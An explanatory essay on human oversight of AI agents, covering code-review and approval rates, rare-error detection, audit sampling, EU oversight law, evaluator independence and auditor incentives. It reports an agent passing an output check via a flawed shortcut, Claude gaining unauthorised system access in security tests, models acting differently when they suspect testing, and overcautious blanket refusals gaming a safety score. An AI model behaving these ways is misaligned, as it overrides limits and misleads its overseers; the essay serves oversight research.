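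*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted reviews of 33,596 changes that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from other agents. A person left a visible review on 16%, although maintainers can read a change without commenting. Such figures depend heavily on the sample. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies drawing on the same public dataset have reached opposite conclusions about how large agents' changes are, how often projects accept them and how much effort they take to review.

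### What users' approvals show

Coding agents may also ask for permission before they edit a file or run a command, which gives reviewers a second queue to check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users catch bad requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are bad. A user who reads them all and rejects the 30 bad ones approves 97%. A user who rejects 30 at random also approves 97% but stops about one bad request. If only 10 requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

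The rate also leaves out every action that users never saw. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. If users have pre-approved routine commands, the requests they still see should be riskier on average, so the 97% rate is somewhat more worrying for them.

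The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, which shows that people are willing to say no when they get one understandable proposal instead of dozens of commands. The figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch, because a user may reject a sound plan simply to take a different approach.

Tests with planted errors give better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who thought they were taking part in an ordinary coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of the decline could be because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Real developers may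 be more careful, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Still, the test shows that people can approve commands they would have refused if they had read them properly.

Experience changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

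This could mean that users supervise less carefully, or only that they supervise differently. A user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it to stop a mistake, instead of refusing to approve a step. Users also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17% were because it was slow or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. To find out whether they supervise better, Anthropic would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes each group missed.

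### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers can miss errors in a queue even when they are trying to find them. Psychologists have studied this since the 2000s with tasks in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage search in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and Becker and colleagues point to studies in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards were rare.

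One explanation is that people give up searching sooner. Another is that they demand more evidence before reporting a target, which can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer notices a warning sign that is nine times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. A change with that sign has a 90% chance of being faulty if half of all changes are faulty, but only about an 8% chance if one in 100 is. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should reject the change in the first case and approve it in the second. But if missing a fault does far more harm than rejecting a sound change, an 8% chance may be a good reason to look again before approving it.

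In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If the same is true of code review, shorter sessions might help more than reminders to be vigilant.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous blood cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because most of them tended to be wrong about the same kind of cell. Investigating whenever any reviewer objects would work better. If three reviewers each miss 51% of faults independently, all three will miss only 13%, so the team will catch 87%. In practice, reviewers' misses overlap, so the team would catch fewer. It would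 also investigate 14% of sound changes if each reviewer independently objected to 5% of them.

Other remedies have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. Planting extra targets helped in the letter-search experiments described earlier, but in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* it was no more sensitive than having two people read each scan.

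These findings may not carry over fully to code. Searching an image takes seconds, while a code reviewer can run the program or ask its author a question. The effect also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Code reviewers often wait weeks to learn this. Someone who approves an agent's commands usually sees at once that nothing has gone wrong, which may teach them to expect the same next time.

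### Auditing, monitoring and steering

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026) compares three alternatives to inspecting every step as it happens: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering the agent by setting its instructions and limits beforehand. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents did routine research tasks.

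In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those results. Its final figures were within the permitted margin, so an output check would have passed them. But when researchers audited its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

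Audits like this take time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer given 50 such records a day could read only about 16, even if they spent the whole working day reading.

Live monitoring lets a person stop a mistake before it spreads, but only if the person can understand the work as fast as the agent does it. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few informative signs instead of a full log. A researcher in the laboratory checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines rose and fell together, an earlier step in the analysis had gone wrong. The plot took seconds to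 read, but small errors might not show. If the agent confused a programming language that counts from zero with one that counts from one, every label would shift by one video frame and the plot would still look right.

Steering an agent can reduce the number of actions its user has to review. A user who blocks the agent from a folder, for example, doesn't have to refuse each attempt to change it. Detailed instructions can also prevent errors, but writing them takes expertise and effort, and the laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to include. One worried that spelling out every step would mean doing the scientific thinking for the agent. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones made it more expensive to run.

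The fieldwork shows in detail how a correct-looking result can hide a bad method. It doesn't show how often that happens or which practice catches the most errors, because it covers one laboratory and measured no catch rates. Its evidence is weakest on live monitoring, since the laboratory's researchers ran the agents first and examined the results later. The practices still address different failures. Limits set beforehand suit irreversible actions, while an audit can reveal a faulty method that nobody anticipated when setting the limits.

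### How many checks it takes to find a rare fault

If a team can't audit everything, it can check a random sample. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a certain fault. The probability that *n* random changes are all free of it is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. A team therefore needs about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, assuming reviewers always recognise the fault.

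If they recognise it only some of the time, the formula becomes

number of checks = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − fault rate × catch rate).

| Catch rate | Checks needed | Working days at 50 checks a day | Working days at 500 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | about 3,000 | 60 | 6 |
| **75%** | about 4,000 | 80 | 8 |
| **25%** | about 12,000 | 240 | 24 |

Quick checks can be better for discovering that a fault exists. If reviewers speed up from 50 to 500 checks a day and the share of cases they catch falls from 75% to 25%, they will probably find the first case in 24 days instead of 80. But some faults take more than a minute to see, so one-minute checks will never find them. Hurried reviewers may also raise more false alarms.

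Reviewing a sample can reveal a fault but will miss most cases of it. In a million changes, 1,000 would contain the fault, and a sample of 4,000 would include about four of those 1,000. Sampling is still useful because one discovery can lead to a wider search. If a reviewer finds that an agent mishandles dates, for example, the team can search the rest of the code for the same pattern and add an automatic test.

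The calculation also depends on the sample being random. If reviewers pick changes that look interesting or are quick to read, finding no problems in them is weak evidence about the rest.

### Reviewing everything, a sample or the riskiest work

Software companies disagree about how much code people should still review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person approve every change, and some want people to review only selected concerns.

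Suppose a team has 200 hours to review 10,000 changes, of which 100 contain a serious fault. A tenth of the changes affect payments, access rights or stored data, and these contain 60 of the faults. Reviewers catch 75% of faults if they spend ten minutes on each change, but only 20% if they spend just over one minute.

| Policy | Time per check | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Review all 10,000 changes** | 1.2 minutes | 20 |
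| **Review a random 1,200** | 10 minutes | 9 |
| **Review the 1,000 risky changes and a random 200 of the rest** | 10 minutes | 46 |

Reviewing by risk does best here because the team knows where most of the faults are. Faults are also in 6% of the risky changes, compared with 1% of all changes, which should make them easier for reviewers to notice. If the risky tenth contained only a tenth of the faults, reviewing by risk would catch about 9 of them, no more than random sampling, and a quick look at everything would be better.

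The 200 random checks catch less than one fault on average, but without them the team would never learn that its idea of risk was wrong. They have about a 49% chance of catching at least one of the 40 faults in the supposedly safe changes. The team would need about 900 such checks to raise this to 95%, and with a similar workload every month it would reach that total in the fifth month.

When to review an agent's action often depends mainly on whether anyone can undo it. A team can audit a sample of file edits the next day, but an email to a customer needs approval before it goes out. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If that share held in a queue of 500 actions, a person would have to approve only four in advance and could examine each carefully. However, Claude classified these actions, and it often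 couldn't see the systems they affected. A company should have people check a sample of the classifications, since an irreversible action that the AI labels as reversible would go ahead without approval.

Speed targets can undermine any of these policies. The company that He and colleagues studied measured completed changes, which showed that output had doubled but not that human review had declined. The researchers recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and tracking code that nobody reads any more.

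### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

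The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that writes ordinary business software will usually fall outside these rules.

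Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also sets no minimum time per decision or minimum catch rate. An employer could therefore train a reviewer, provide a stop button and still send them 500 cases a day.

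Regulators and courts will decide whether such oversight counts as effective, but an employer can test whether it works. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance, and recommends testing whether people still detect failures after using a system repeatedly. An employer could do this with sentinel tasks, including some near the end of a shift.

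## Keeping reviewers independent of the developers they judge

Planted errors can show whether reviewers notice a fault, but not whether they will report one that could delay a launch. That depends partly on what they stand to lose by reporting it. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects a 90% chance of renewal after a favourable report, but only 60% after a critical one. Criticism then costs the firm $300,000 on average, even if nobody at the developer threatens it. The firm might criticise a model freely in the first year of a three-year contract but hesitate in the last month. Contract raters can lose a project without warning, so they face this pressure all the time.

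### Employees with shares and deadlines

AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a warning can cost an employee money even if nobody retaliates. Suppose a tester owns shares worth $1 million and expects a warning to delay a launch and lower the share price by 2%, or $20,000. The tester also expects the price to fall by 30% if the company releases the model and the fault comes to light. The tester then gains financially from warning only if the chance of the fault coming to light after release is above 2/30, or about 7%. Shares therefore give employees a reason to report faults that would probably embarrass the company, but no reason to report disasters that are unlikely or harms that other people bear.

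Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism. In its exit agreements, OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024, after it became publicly known.

A launch date adds to the pressure because it leaves testers less time to gather evidence for their concerns, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Testers also usually report to people responsible for the company's commercial success. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust hold the power to veto big advances in capability. The company can change this policy at any time.

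At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board governs safety practices across the company. One of its members, Paul Christiano, helped invent RLHF. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that developers should probably slow down now because the risk of an AI takeover is exceptionally high. He was speaking personally in these lectures, which show that a committee member can criticise the industry in public but not that the committee would stop a launch.

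Employees can check one another's work, but they share an employer. Four people wrote the main text of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and two others at the company reviewed it. Anthropic published their review alongside one by METR, a nonprofit evaluation group.

When a reviewer resigns over safety concerns, the public learns of them, but the company loses someone who was willing to object. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and said AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week and "felt forced" to do so. The dismissals alone don't show retaliation, but colleagues who don't know the reasons may become more cautious.

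The law protects some of those who stay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It would probably not protect a tester who reported that a chatbot was too flattering, or most contract raters.

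The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect contractors as well as employees. But they apply to reports of illegal conduct, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. The rules' protection from dismissal also doesn't compensate employees if their warning lowers the value of their shares.

### What outside evaluators need from developers

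Outside evaluators can avoid some of these conflicts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for choosing them, including that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which it needs for evaluations and also uses for research and engineering. METR therefore risks no fees when it publishes a critical report, but it could lose access that it can't get elsewhere.

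Developers also still choose their evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that experts see this as a threat to independence. Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In October 2026, Anthropic announced three levels of access:

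| Level | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| **Second** | More information | Findings without approval, but Anthropic can redact parts |
| **Third** | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

METR is at the third level. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content.

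SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review. This gives SecureBio a reason not to displease the company, much as the prospect of a contract renewal would.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's most informative test so far began before these terms existed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that as of July its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. The argument had eight parts, including claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also included a review of its assessment by Claude, the system being assessed.

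In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

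The reviewers had read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on the internal report, so they were unlikely to discover anything it left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

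This shows that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic even though Anthropic could veto the review, and that Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published. It is weaker evidence about vetoes in general, because the public never sees the reviews that developers block. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so it is unknown whether Anthropic would have allowed a finding of high risk to be published. The review appeared three months after the date it assessed, when no launch depended on it.

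METR's other reviews fill some of these gaps. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that models automating research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, since Anthropic later gave METR much more access.

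In November, after a study with extensive internal data, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they already had, though it accepted that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

METR published these findings while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but the timing was not necessarily a hard test of METR's independence. Investors may have welcomed the best-known finding, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It would have been a harder test if METR had found that the company's most profitable model was too dangerous to sell.

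Redactions limit what readers can learn from a reviewer, even one willing to criticise. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, it saw five passages that were missing from the public version. For the November study, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted information, and it did so. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that some of the findings "that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted". Readers therefore know that something important is missing but can't weigh it. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

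An outside review can also reveal problems before the evaluators write anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search left some transcripts out. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

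### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists have randomly assigned factories to different kinds of auditor, but nobody has done the same with AI developers and their evaluators. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change the auditors' incentives.

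Under the existing system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. In 29% of cases, auditors falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit, often giving a figure just below it. For fine particles and dust, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit when the true figure was 59%.

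The experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

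The changes cut false reports of compliance from 29% of cases to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

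The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work, and if checks were the only change, factories could still hire lenient auditors. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

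### What AI evaluation could copy

Random assignment and central payment would work even where nobody can measure the truth. A regulator could collect fees from developers, set the rate and choose the evaluator at random. With the $1 million contract, criticising the developer would no longer cost the evaluator $300,000, because the developer would have no say in renewing it.

But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer organisations can assess a frontier AI system. Even with only a handful of evaluators, random assignment would stop a developer from picking a lenient one, but the evaluators' staff might soften their criticism in the hope of a job at one of the developers. Developers would also have to open their systems to evaluators they hadn't chosen, and they are already reluctant to share secrets with the ones they choose.

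Re-checks can work for some claims. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests or reread a sample of transcripts. It could check whether a model had internet access during a test, or what share of planted misbehaviour a developer's monitor catches. Evaluators could then earn more for accuracy, as in Gujarat.

Reviewers cannot check the claim that catastrophic risk is low by repeating such a reading. If a model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, an evaluator who had called the risk negligible would still look right 95% of the time. Agreement from a second team would show that the judgement was reliable, but not that it was valid. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of auditing AI companies is premature for this reason. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine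 human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false.

Developers could make more claims that are easy to audit, such as "our monitor catches at least 80% of planted sabotage attempts" rather than "our monitoring is strong." An evaluator could test the monitor on 200 attempts that the developer hasn't seen and estimate the catch rate to within about six percentage points, though only for the kinds of sabotage that somebody thought to plant.

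The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that could fine factories or cut off their electricity. More honest reports on AI may change little unless someone with the power to act on them does so.

### Paying auditors for what they catch

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model a government that rewards auditors for every violation they find but can't tell good auditors from bad ones. If companies behave well whenever their auditor is competent, competent auditors find little and earn little, so nobody invests in better methods. They recommend paying auditors by default and withholding the money only if evidence emerges that they missed something they should have caught. This avoids punishing auditors who deter misconduct, but it works only if missed problems are eventually discovered.

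Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find a related problem with penalties. In their model, one party decides whether to misbehave and an auditor decides whether to check. Neither has a reason to change its behaviour when

rate of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / (reward for good behaviour − payoff when caught).

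Suppose a catch earns the auditor 10, an audit costs 1 and a false alarm costs 2. The other party then behaves well 75% of the time. If that party gains 2 by misbehaving, and being caught leaves it 10 worse off than behaving well, the auditor audits 20% of the time.

Now suppose the penalty for being caught rises to 20. The audit rate falls to 10%, but good behaviour stays at 75%. The larger penalty deters misconduct at first, but auditors then have less to find and check less often, until the two effects cancel out. In this model, raising the reward for a catch to 30 does increase good behaviour, to 29/32, or 91%, and cheaper audits also increase it.

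The model describes two AI systems in training, one that answers questions and one that checks the answers. Agarwal and colleagues note that the balance between the two is unstable, so they keep adjusting the rewards as both systems learn. In their experiments with a small model, this cut hallucinations in programming tasks by up to 52%. The same logic could apply to a commercial audit firm, but it applies less to a nonprofit such as METR, which earns nothing for finding a problem and presumably has other reasons to look.

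### What developers' own metrics can still show

Outside evaluators can't repeat every test, so they have to rely partly on the developer's figures, which can be misleading even if nobody has falsified them. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model would do well on a test that counts refusals, but fail people who need help.

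A metric can be useful for comparisons even when its absolute level is wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about whether they are being tested. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the test scores made them look worse than they were. But models with better scores tended to behave better in real use. An evaluator could have used the scores to rank the models, but not to estimate how often each would ignore a warning in real use. Even the ranking could be wrong if a developer trained some of the models to do well on the test.

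Developers also have reasons to volunteer some informative metrics. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a funder who pays a worker to do a job without knowing what it will cost the worker. Suppose the funder values each job at 10, and its cost is equally likely to be 2, 3, 7 or 8. The funder's best offer is 3, so only jobs that cost 2 or 3 get done. The worker's average profit is 0.25 per potential job.

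If the worker reveals a metric that identifies the two expensive kinds of job, the funder will offer 8 for those and 3 for the rest. All the jobs will get done, the worker's average profit will double to 0.5, and the funder will gain too. But revealing a metric that identifies only the cheapest jobs would lower the pay for those to 2 and leave the worker with no profit. The worker therefore has a reason to reveal the first metric and hide the second.

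By the same logic, a developer seeking a subsidy or a longer deadline for safety work would readily share evidence that the work is difficult, but not evidence that it is cheap. An evaluator should therefore ask which measures the developer tracks but doesn't publish.

Wang and colleagues also assume that anyone who reveals a metric can't falsify it or hide individual results. Developers can often do both. An evaluator with access to the original logs can check for falsified figures. To prevent selective reporting, a regulator could require a developer that publishes a safety metric to keep reporting it for every later model, even when the results get worse.
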